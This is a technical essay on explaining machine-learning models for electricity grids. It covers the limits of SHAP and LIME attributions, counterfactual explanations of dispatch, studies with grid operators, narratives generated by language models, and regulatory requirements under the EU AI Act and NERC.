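A ranking over thousands of cases is weak evidence that the explanation of one case is right. The four-node grid allows a much stricter test, because an analyst can calculate the margin from the equation for any combination of inputs. The analyst could calculate exact Shapley values for the equation and compare them with those for the trained model, using the same background rows for both. Leaving out p1, which follows from the other three power inputs, gives 2,048 sets of known inputs. With 100 background rows, each explanation would require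 solving the equation 204,800 times.

If the two sets of attributions differed, the analyst would know that the model had learned something other than the physics, even if it classified the case correctly. Hamilton and colleagues' comparison with the PTDFs did part of this, but it tested only the total of the attributions. The four-node grid is harder to test because reaction time and price response act jointly, so the way SHAP divides the credit between them would affect the comparison. No such equation exists for a real solar plant or a city's demand, so an engineer has to rely on deletion tests and partial knowledge, such as the fact that a solar plant produces nothing at night.

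## From an attribution to a cause or an action

The generator with the larger SHAP attribution is not always the more useful one to adjust. Suppose an operator wants to relieve line 4-5, which in the familiar case carries 29.9 MW from bus 5 to bus 4. SHAP attributes +82.6 MW to generator 2 and −10.2 MW to generator 3. But generator 2 produces only 15 MW, and shutting it down would shift the flow by about 5 MW, whereas cutting generator 3 by about 49 MW would bring the flow to zero.

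Hamilton and colleagues do not calculate this, but it follows from their PTDFs. In each row below, generator 1 makes up the difference in output:

| Action | Calculation | Change in flow | New flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down generator 2 | −0.3613 × (−15.0) | +5.4 MW | −24.5 MW |
| Cut generator 3 by 48.6 MW | −0.6152 × (−48.6) | +29.9 MW | 0.0 MW |

SHAP ranks generator 2 first because its output is 229 MW below average. That difference does not measure the effect of changing output by another megawatt, or how much further the generator can cut its output.

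The sign of an attribution can also mislead. An operator who wants to bring the line's flow from −29.9 MW up to zero might turn up generator 2 because its attribution is positive. But an extra 50 MW from generator 2 would take the flow to −48 MW and load the line more heavily. The attribution is positive only because the generator's output is low.

An action on a grid also changes at least two things at once, since supply has to match demand. If generator 2, rather than generator 1, replaced generator 3's lost output, each megawatt moved would change the flow by only 0.6152 − 0.3613 = 0.254 MW, and the operator would have to move 118 MW instead of 49. A list with one number per input can't show that the effect depends on which generator replaces the lost output.

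With a linear model, an analyst can calculate the effect of one megawatt by dividing the attribution by the distance from the average: 82.6 / (15.0 − 243.6) ≈ −0.361. This method does not work reliably with more complex models.

### Why no rule for reading attributions is safe

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), a preprint later published in PNAS, proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up (local accuracy). It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions of each input, it gives each input the attribution that input would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

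An attribution alone does not show how the prediction would respond to a change in that input near the present case. The proof shows that any attribution can go with any local response. Suppose a model with one input predicts a flow of 50 MW when a generator produces 100 MW, and its predictions average 40 MW over the background data. The attribution is +10 MW whether the prediction rises, falls or stays flat as generation increases from 90 to 110 MW. If the curve changes shape in that range, a change elsewhere can keep the average at 40 MW.

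Therefore, no rule for reading attributions can guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule correctly classifies every model with a rising response at least 80% of the time, it also classifies some models with a falling response as rising about 80% of the time.

The theorem requires that the input can vary on both sides of its present value, that the background includes values outside the range in question, and that the family of models is rich enough to combine any local response with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models do not, which is why the division worked for line 4-5. Tree ensembles do not strictly meet it because their predictions move in steps, but a large ensemble can approximate such curves closely, so it would be unwise to treat them as exempt.

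A worst-case theorem does not show how often attributions mislead in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether raising or lowering it gave the higher prediction. They tried to predict the direction from the attribution, taking a large positive value to mean that raising the input raises the prediction. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing almost everywhere. The model's slope and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method worked well on images.

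The experiments test the reading that many users would make, which also fails for generator 2. A rule that considered whether an input is above or below average might have done better on the simpler tables, although the theorem rules out any guarantee. The version of LIME in the experiments also drew its cases from a narrow region around the case being explained and used no bins, so its better results do not apply to the Python library's default settings.

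Running the model again with the changed input works better. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if a model's slope has a known limit, trying n random values of an input detects an effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2 × smallest effect of interest / (steepest slope × size of the change))ⁿ

and never raises a false alarm. For an effect of 0.01, a slope of at most 1 and a change of up to 0.05, five trials are enough for a probability of 92%. The number grows exponentially with the inputs that change together, and for ten inputs it is roughly 20,000. But an operator usually asks about one or two generators, which takes a handful of predictions. The KernelSHAP explanation of a 21-input model took about 209,000.

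### Trying the change in a simulator

A model's response to a changed input is only a prediction. Whether the grid would respond the same way depends on whether the model learned a cause or a coincidence. The surest way to find out is to make the change, which researchers can do on a simulated grid.

Hamilton and Papadopoulos took a standard 39-bus test grid and replaced conventional generators with wind farms in stages. They simulated faults under 3,762 operating conditions and described each condition by 223 quantities. They trained neural networks to predict the critical clearing time, one for each of 25 busbars and one for the shortest time anywhere on the grid.

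For busbar 25, the SHAP values suggested that disconnecting generator 8 shortens the clearing time. To test this, Hamilton and Papadopoulos re-simulated the 423 conditions that involved disconnecting generator 8, this time with the generator fully connected. The median clearing time rose from 0.39 to 0.42 seconds, and the lower end of the range rose from 0.19 to 0.25 seconds. This is good evidence of a cause because they directly changed the generator's connection. It is weaker evidence for SHAP because generator 8 connects to the grid at busbar 25 and, as they acknowledge, engineering judgement supports the same rule. They also compare the two sets of results as a whole, so it is unclear whether the clearing time fell in some conditions with the generator connected.

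They did not test their other rules in this way. One is to keep generator 7 below 55% of its capacity, because its SHAP values for the shortest clearing time turn negative above that level. But a SHAP value changes sign roughly where an input's effect equals its average effect over the background, so the limit would have been higher if the simulated conditions had included more hours with generator 7 heavily loaded. For line 4-5, the same reasoning would give a limit of 251 MW for generator 3, which is its average output. A safer way to set a limit is to start from the clearing time the protection equipment needs and simulate which loadings achieve it.

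Using simulated data is not enough to make attributions causal. In this study, a program chose the cheapest generator outputs for each condition, and the wind capacity closely followed the conventional capacity it replaced. Many of the 223 inputs therefore moved together, and SHAP divided the credit among them. Hamilton and Papadopoulos warn that SHAP values reveal associations and that a causal claim needs further validation.

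Kilembe, Hamilton and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Explainable machine learning*, tested SHAP-based rules in a way closer to what a control room does. They trained neural networks to predict how frequency behaves at different places on a modified version of the same grid. They derived simple rules from the SHAP values and added them as constraints to the program that chooses the generators' outputs. When they simulated the resulting schedules, they found that such rules can make the system more secure.

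*Application of Machine Learning for Power System Frequency Stability* (Kilembe, 2025), a thesis on the same work, compares a schedule made without the rules to three cases where the rules target how fast the frequency changes at bus 34, the extreme value across the system, or both. This tests the whole action, including the changes the program makes at other generators to keep supply and demand equal. It would also be useful to know whether constraints chosen by an experienced engineer work equally well.

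### Learning causes from records of real grids

Nobody can rerun last winter with less wind, so studies of real grids have to infer causes from records. SHAP can help only by showing which associations a model has learned.

*Revealing drivers and risks for power grid frequency stability with explainable AI*, by Kruse, Schäfer and Witthaut, covers the separate grids of continental Europe, the Nordic countries and Great Britain from 2015 to 2019. The researchers trained XGBoost models on 66 hourly inputs to predict, among other things, how sharply the frequency jumps around the start of an hour, when power stations move to the schedules they have sold.

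In the SHAP results, output changes from some kinds of power station went with frequency jumps in the same direction, and those from other kinds with jumps in the opposite direction. For hard coal, the direction differed between grids. The researchers' explanation was that stations that change their output faster than others on their grid push the frequency, while slower ones lag behind and offset the jump. Hard coal is among the faster types in continental Europe, where nuclear and lignite are slower still, but among the slower types in Britain.

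This is a better argument for a cause than a SHAP chart alone, because the ramping speeds come from technical data on power stations rather than from the model. British gas stations were the one exception. They are fast, but their output changes went with frequency jumps in the opposite direction. The researchers' explanation is that gas is Britain's main source of balancing power, so the frequency drives the gas stations rather than the reverse. That is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the result. An operator who read the chart as a list of causes would have concluded that gas stations dampen frequency jumps merely by following their schedules.

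Hourly data makes such reversals hard to spot because it hides which event came first within the hour. One safeguard is to use only inputs known the day before, since a forecast can't be a reaction to the next day's frequency. A common cause could still influence both the forecast and the frequency. The researchers conclude that SHAP values do not give scientific insights on their own, but can lead to discoveries when combined with knowledge of the field.

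A later study, *Revealing interactions between HVDC cross-area flows and frequency stability with explainable AI* (2022), examined the direct-current links between such grids. Here too, it is hard to tell whether the flows affect the frequency or the other way round, because operators can use these links to support the frequency as well as to trade power.

When the market's schedule would overload a line, German grid operators pay some power stations to reduce output and others to increase it, or make trades with a similar effect. *Identifying drivers and mitigators for congestion and redispatch* (Titz, Pütz and Witthaut, 2023) uses gradient-boosted trees to predict the hourly volume of these interventions from May 2019 to January 2023. The model uses only day-ahead inputs, because actual generation and cross-border flows already include the effects of the interventions.

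Their simplest model has six inputs and an R² of 0.74. Wind power in northern Germany raises the predicted volume most, as expected, since much of that power has to travel south. As the grid's layout would suggest, imports from Denmark also raise it, while imports from France, which arrive on the far side of the bottleneck, lower it.

Other results made no physical sense. Hydropower in the north-east had a high importance, although there is hardly any there, so Titz and colleagues removed it. They also repeatedly dropped the input with the lowest SHAP importance, but this never eliminated the Czech electricity price. The price had been unusually high in the last months of the data, when interventions were frequent. Replacing it with a rolling average barely affected accuracy, so they concluded that the model used the price mainly to recognise the period, and removed it as well. This removal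 accounted for most of the accuracy gap between the six-input model and a 42-input model with an R² of 0.78. The 42-input model was therefore more accurate but a worse guide to causes, and ranking inputs by SHAP importance had kept the misleading price in the model.

Hydropower in southern Germany ranks second in the six-input model and lowers the predicted volume, which makes sense because it supplies the south without using the north-south lines. To test whether it was only a proxy for the season, Titz and colleagues replaced it with a rolling average and with an artificial seasonal curve. Accuracy dropped clearly both times, and they concluded that hydropower has a real effect. But they also found the effect far too large for the small installed capacity, and suggested that the input partly represents hydropower in Austria and Switzerland.

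The replacement test shows that the season isn't the whole explanation, but any input that carries information about Alpine hydropower would also pass it. Grid operators who arranged for more hydropower in southern Germany alone should therefore expect much less relief than the SHAP chart implies.

Titz and colleagues also suggest that dividing Germany into two price zones would reduce congestion. The argument is sound as far as it rests on how the market works, since the current market algorithm ignores line limits inside Germany. The SHAP analysis adds little to it, because the data only cover hours with a single German price zone, and a split would change prices and cross-border flows together in ways the data don't include.

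### The smallest change that gives a different result

For a counterfactual explanation, the user chooses a result and a search finds the smallest change to the inputs that would produce it. The smallest change in total megawatts that would bring the flow on line 4-5 to zero is the 48.6 MW cut at generator 3, because that generator has the larger PTDF.

The smallest change depends on how the user measures size. Minimising the sum of squared changes spreads the reduction over both generators, cutting generator 2 by 21 MW and generator 3 by 36 MW. But generator 2 is producing only 15 MW, so the search must also include the generators' limits. With those limits, it would shut down generator 2 and cut generator 3 by 40 MW.

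*Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (Fritz and Bukhsh, 2025) applies the idea to optimal dispatch, the calculation that finds the cheapest generator outputs that stay within the lines' limits. This calculation uses no machine-learning model, but its results can be just as puzzling. In Great Britain, owners of cheap units want to know why the system operator, NESO, passes them over.

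Their example has five buses and five generators of up to 500 MW. Generator 5 is the cheapest, at $10 per MWh, yet it runs at only 233.8 MW while one that costs $30 produces 485.9 MW. Four lines are full, so it isn't clear which of them is responsible. Fritz and Bukhsh ask why generator 5 does not produce at least 400 MW, and search for

the smallest total change in demand for which the cheapest dispatch has generator 5 at 400 MW or more

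The answer is a rise in demand at one bus from 140 to 190 MW. The other generators would together produce 116 MW less. The change relieves the line between buses 1 and 4. An engineer would probably have suspected the line between buses 4 and 5 instead, because extra capacity there would have saved the most money.

In a second example, the program schedules an expensive unit for the morning peak although a cheaper one is available. The cheaper unit could not run because demand rose too steeply between 6 and 8 a.m. It could have run if demand at 7 a.m. had been about 18 MW lower.

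The search is hard because each candidate change in demand has its own cheapest dispatch. Fritz and Bukhsh tried 200 such questions on each of nine test grids and allowed ten minutes per question. Their most exact method solved all 200 on each grid of up to 89 buses, 153 on a 118-bus grid and none on a 300-bus grid. A shortcut that used 5,000 previous solutions to rule out unlikely combinations of full lines solved all 200 on the largest grid, in 6.6 seconds on average.

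The shortcut doesn't always find the smallest change. On a 30-bus grid, the changes it found averaged 21% of peak demand, compared with 6% for the exact method, and a user couldn't tell that a smaller one existed. The dispatch calculation also leaves out the requirement that the grid survive the loss of any single line, which often determines the dispatch on a real grid.

A counterfactual answers "what should I change?" better than an attribution does. It gives the size of the change, accounts for inputs that have to change together, and stays within any limits the user supplies. An attribution needs no target output, so it is the better tool for someone who only wants to know why a forecast is unusual. For a solar forecast, there may be nothing to change, since operators can't control cloud cover.

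A counterfactual is useful as advice only if the person asking can change the inputs. Fritz and Bukhsh let only demand vary, so their answer explains the dispatch to the owner of generator 5, but the owner can't act on it. A grid operator with a large battery at the right bus could add the 50 MW by charging it. Fritz and Bukhsh note that the search could vary the generators' bids instead of demand, which might show the owner what price would have been low enough.

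Applying the same search to a machine-learning model adds the risk that the model is wrong. Fritz and Bukhsh search the dispatch calculation itself, so with the exact method the new dispatch is the cheapest for the changed demand. A search through a neural network that predicts clearing times, however, could return a schedule that the network wrongly predicts is safe. An operator should therefore simulate the suggested schedule before using it, as Hamilton and Papadopoulos did with their rule for generator 8.

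## What operators need, and what has been tested with them

A control-room operator looking at a low solar forecast has to decide how much reserve to buy, while the engineer who trained the model wants to know whether it learned something wrong. Khan and colleagues argue that such needs differ too much for one explanation method to meet them all.

| Reader | Question | Most useful result from the tools | What is missing |
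|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Why is tomorrow's forecast low, and how wrong could it be? | SHAP attributions for that hour | The likely range, and a warning about unfamiliar conditions |
| Forecaster | Has the model learned an artefact of the data? | LIME or SHAP for individual errors, ELI5's permutation importance for the test year | The effect of retraining without the suspect input |
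| Plant owner | Which conditions cost us output? | SHAP on a model trained to predict the losses | The fault on site |
| Regulator | Does the model behave sensibly all year? | Average size of the SHAP attributions | Error records and limits of use |

The tools suit forecasters best because forecasters ask about the model. For example, the German congestion researchers learned from SHAP that their model relied on the Czech electricity price.

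A plant owner can easily use SHAP to explain the wrong number. Suppose a model estimates from measured sunshine that a solar farm should be producing 40 MW, and the farm produces 30 MW. SHAP can explain the 40 MW estimate, but the owner wants to know why output is 10 MW short. The owner could train a second model to predict the shortfall and explain its predictions. That might show that losses grow after weeks without rain, but someone would still have to inspect the panels to confirm the cause.

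An explanation of one forecast is of little use to a regulator, who needs evidence about many predictions. In *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML*, a presentation by two staff members of the Texas grid operator ERCOT, Tirupati and Fu (2025) report that ERCOT asks that its applications be reliable, reproducible, interpretable, trustworthy and traceable. Their reasons include legal disputes and regulatory compliance. A SHAP chart helps with interpretability, but the other four qualities depend on testing and record-keeping.

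### The range of a forecast and unfamiliar conditions

Operators size reserves from the range of plausible outcomes, but an attribution explains only a single number, so the range needs its own model and its own test. Khan and colleagues trained LightGBM to predict the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the Porto plant's output. The interval between the outer two should have contained 80% of the measurements but contained only 64.5%. They then used six months of earlier data to measure how far each observation lay inside or outside its interval, and widened the intervals by 0.32 kW on each side as a result. The wider intervals contained 81.7% of the test measurements. A SHAP chart of the median forecast would have been the same before and after this correction.

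SHAP can also explain the range itself. *Evaluating model performance*, a study of Panama's national demand, applies it to the lower and upper bounds of interval forecasts to help users tell the more accurate forecasts from the less accurate ones. Because SHAP attributions can be subtracted, an analyst can go one step further and explain the width:

attribution to the width = attribution to the upper bound − attribution to the lower bound

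If forecast cloud lowers the upper bound of a solar farm's predicted output by 12 MW and the lower bound by 22 MW, it widens the interval by 10 MW. Knowing this is probably more useful to someone buying reserve than knowing how cloud changes the middle forecast.

The other missing item is a warning that a case lies outside the model's training data. The nine-bus model shows why a chart cannot supply one. Its training data stop at 500 MW for each generator. If generator 3 produced 600 MW, XGBoost would treat it much like 500 MW, and SHAP would attribute about −153 MW to it, whereas the linear formula gives −215 MW. The attributions would still add up to the prediction, and nothing on the chart would look odd.

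The review *AI explainability and governance in smart energy systems* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's four principles for explainable AI include "Knowledge Limits", which means that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. LIME, SHAP and ELI5 do not check this. A simple check is to print each input's training range beside its bar, which would catch the 600 MW value but not an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as high demand on a public holiday. To catch those combinations, the software could measure the distance to the nearest training cases.

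### Studies with grid and plant operators

Many papers describe their explanations as meant for operators. Southam and colleagues write that their wind-power method "empowers grid operators", and Abubakkar and colleagues call their SHAP results "operator-facing". But it is hard to find studies that gave working operators explanations from LIME, SHAP or ELI5 and measured their decisions.

*Demystifying Cyberattacks* (Paul, Vijayshankar and Macwan, 2024), from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, shows what can go wrong without such a test. The researchers trained XGBoost to detect false data from a solar installation and used LIME to explain its alarms. They created the false data by multiplying random values by about five or deleting them, so the attacks were easy to spot, and accuracy was close to 100%. For one alarm, LIME gave three inputs coefficients that favoured "normal", and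 the researchers inferred that the attacker had not touched those inputs. But a manipulated value that looked ordinary to the model would get the same kind of coefficient, so an operator who made the same inference might trust a corrupted measurement.

The study that comes closest to testing attributions is *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, in which Dix, Koltermann and colleagues built a dashboard for a 900 MW coal unit at Boxberg in Germany. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce sensor readings from normal operation. When it reproduces the current readings badly, the dashboard reports an anomaly, and a chart shows how much each sensor contributed to the error. Other panels show similar past events, related alarms, and each signal's actual course next to the network's reproduction of it.

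In September 2023, the researchers interviewed five operators for about 15 minutes each and asked them to rate every panel from 0 to 4. All five gave the chart of sensor contributions the highest rating, because it would help them decide where to send a colleague to look. This is encouraging for attributions in general, although the chart used neither LIME nor SHAP. The operators also agreed that the software should only raise alerts and never act by itself. They gave their opinions after the dashboard's developers presented it and did not use it to diagnose any faults, so the study cannot show whether it would have helped them find the cause faster. The sensor with the largest error may also only be where a problem elsewhere became visible.

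TenneT, the Dutch high-voltage grid operator, has put an AI tool into its control room. GridOptions looks for ways to relieve overloaded lines in the next 24 hours by switching connections at substations. It shows several strategies and the line loadings each would produce, without attributions, and the operator chooses. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight of its users, one at a time, in the control room. Every operator completed the 11 steps of a set task, four of them without difficulty. Three operators then used the tool freely and reported almost no workload. Trust averaged 69 out of 100.

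The operators can check a proposed strategy by looking at the loadings, which answers their question more directly than a list of what influenced an algorithm. But the researchers say the test included no situations in which the tool made poor proposals, so the operators' moderate trust could be too high or too low.

Only one of these studies compared work with and without the AI. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, used a simulated control room at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. A neural network proposed actions to keep the grid within its limits if a piece of equipment failed. The only participant, an engineer with control-room experience, solved each scenario both ways on different days. He was slightly faster without the recommendations, but the difference was not statistically significant.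 He often disregarded them, partly because they departed from normal practice. The recommendations also identified places on the grid by bus number, while operators know the substations by name. The researchers concluded that greater transparency may not build trust unless the recommendations also improve.

One participant can't show how operators in general behave, but the method is worth copying. The longer account, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), scores each solution by the time it took, the number and size of the actions, and how far the grid still exceeded its limits. A test of SHAP could use the same scores. Operators would handle the same hours with and without the chart, including some hours with badly wrong forecasts. The main result would be how often they followed a wrong forecast in each case. If each of TenneT's eight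 operators judged 20 hours, that would give 160 decisions.

ERCOT's presentation comes closest to a grid company's own account of using explanations. It lists AI forecasts of battery charge and of large flexible loads (big customers that can cut their consumption) as already in operation. It then describes what explainable AI "can" show about those customers, such as how they respond to price or temperature. It names no explanation tool and reports no results, so it is evidence that ERCOT is interested in explainable AI, but not that it uses SHAP or LIME.

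### Experiments outside the energy sector

Controlled experiments in other fields give some reason to worry that explanations can lead to misplaced trust. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

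Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked about 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw a linear model with its weights, and others saw only its inputs and prediction. People who saw a short list of weights were better at working out what the model would predict, but not at deciding when to follow it. Those who saw the weights were also worse at noticing the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted them.

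Information about a model's performance may help more. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), people predicted incomes with an AI's help. Telling them how well the AI performed improved their results, and telling them its strengths and weaknesses brought their trust closer to the AI's actual reliability. For a solar forecast, the equivalent might be a note that the model tends to predict too much output on overcast days.

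The participants in these experiments were not operators at work. Experience may make an operator quicker to spot a strange forecast, while time pressure and hundreds of correct forecasts in a row may make them slower. Until someone tests whether a SHAP chart makes operators more careful, a grid company should not assume that it does.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a table of attributions into a paragraph that is easier to read, but it can introduce errors, the simplest being a wrong rank, sign or value for an input. *How good is my story?* (2024) describes a way to catch these errors automatically. A second language model extracts the rank, sign and value that the paragraph gives for each input, and these can then be compared with the SHAP table. To test the extractor, the researchers shuffled the SHAP values among the inputs before the first model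 wrote its text. The extractor found errors in every resulting text.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses these checks to correct the text. In one example, about a school student, the paragraph gave the wrong value for how often the student went out, reversed the effect of weekend drinking and swapped the ranks of two inputs. An ordinary program compares the extracted facts with the table and reports each mismatch, and the language model then rewrites the paragraph. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of five models, three rounds of correction cut the number of unfaithful texts by 90%.

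The errors can also affect some people more than others. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain rejected applications for credit, promotion and university places. Certain input values prompted plausible but false statements, and these values were more common in some social groups than in others. The differences between groups disappeared with a more faithful model, so newer models will probably do better. In a grid report, a language model could likewise replace a surprising attribution with a familiar but false explanation about clouds.

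None of these tests used energy data. The July 2026 framework for energy systems uses a language model to explain its SHAP and LIME results, but reports no check of those explanations. The prompt also asks for potential biases, which a list of attributions cannot reveal, so any biases the model lists are guesses.

Even a text that passes all three checks can mislead. For line 4-5, a language model might write, "Generator 2 raises the flow by 82.6 MW." The input, sign and value are right, but an operator could wrongly read the sentence as advice to turn generator 2 up. A better sentence would be, "Generator 2 is producing 229 MW less than average, which raises the predicted flow by 83 MW." The software has to give the language model both the average and the attribution for it to write this.

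For a control room, a fixed template may be the safer choice. Dix and colleagues added one to their dashboard after the interviews, so the operators had no chance to try it. It fills the blanks in a prepared paragraph, and a rule turns any anomaly score above the 75th percentile into the words "very high". The text is stiff, but it can't contain an invented cause, and engineers can check every sentence the template can produce.

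### Models that people can read directly

Cynthia Rudin rejects separate explanations of black-box models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Her main argument is that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would equal the model and nobody would need the black box. Some explanations must therefore be wrong, and the user doesn't know which. She also denies that accuracy usually requires a black box. She argues that simple models often do about as well on tables of meaningful, carefully prepared inputs. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

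The argument applies most strongly to LIME, because LIME replaces the model with a simpler one. SHAP's sums are exact, but a user can still draw a wrong conclusion from a correct chart.

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. In Porto the difference was modest, with a typical error of 12.32% of capacity for linear regression and 11.61% for the best model. Most of the improvement came from better inputs, as Rudin would predict. But the regression had 21 inputs, several of them nearly identical, and the weights of such inputs can have opposite signs for no physical reason. An operator might find it as hard to read as a forest. A regression on forecast irradiance alone is easy to read, and its error was 14.10%. The choice is therefore between the best model, with an error of about 11.6%, and a readable one with an error somewhere between 12.3% and 14.1%. The cost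 of the extra error depends on how much more reserve the operator has to buy.

The case for a readable model is strongest where engineers already know the form of the answer. For example, a formula with two PTDFs gives the flow on line 4-5 directly, while XGBoost only approximates it. The case is weaker for critical clearing times, where the researchers tried simple models first and found they were not accurate enough. Readable models also need the same safeguards as other models, since people in the apartment experiment overlooked large errors even when they could see the model's weights.

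### What the rules require

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists as high-risk the use of AI in safety components for managing and operating critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity. The Act's recitals describe these components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure or people's health and safety. A model that decides when to disconnect an overloaded line would probably qualify, but a solar forecast for market bids probably would not. Forecasts that control rooms use to set reserves are harder to classify.

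For systems that qualify, Article 13 requires the provider to make them transparent enough for the company using them to interpret the output. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who understand the system's limits, can override it and are aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. SHAP could help a provider meet the transparency requirement. Tested error rates and a warning about unfamiliar conditions seem at least as relevant to both articles.

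Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Van den Bulck and colleagues rely on it in their study because it entitles a rejected credit applicant to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the AI system's role. However, the article expressly excludes systems listed under critical infrastructure, so a household that loses power because of a high-risk grid system can't use it to demand an explanation.

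The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the duties on Annex III systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A company planning such a system should check the amended text for the date that applies.

In North America, the binding rules for the high-voltage grid are the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). These standards regulate the work and the people who do it, regardless of the software used. For example, transmission operators must ensure that someone assesses the state of their system at least every 30 minutes, and certified operators must staff the real-time desks. NERC has also published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, but its white papers are only advisory.

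The AI Act and NERC's standards do not mention or require LIME, SHAP or ELI5, and NIST's four voluntary principles do not prescribe a tool either. A grid company can therefore choose a readable model, a post-hoc explanation or a well-tested interval forecast, as long as its operators can interpret the result and remain responsible for what they do with it.
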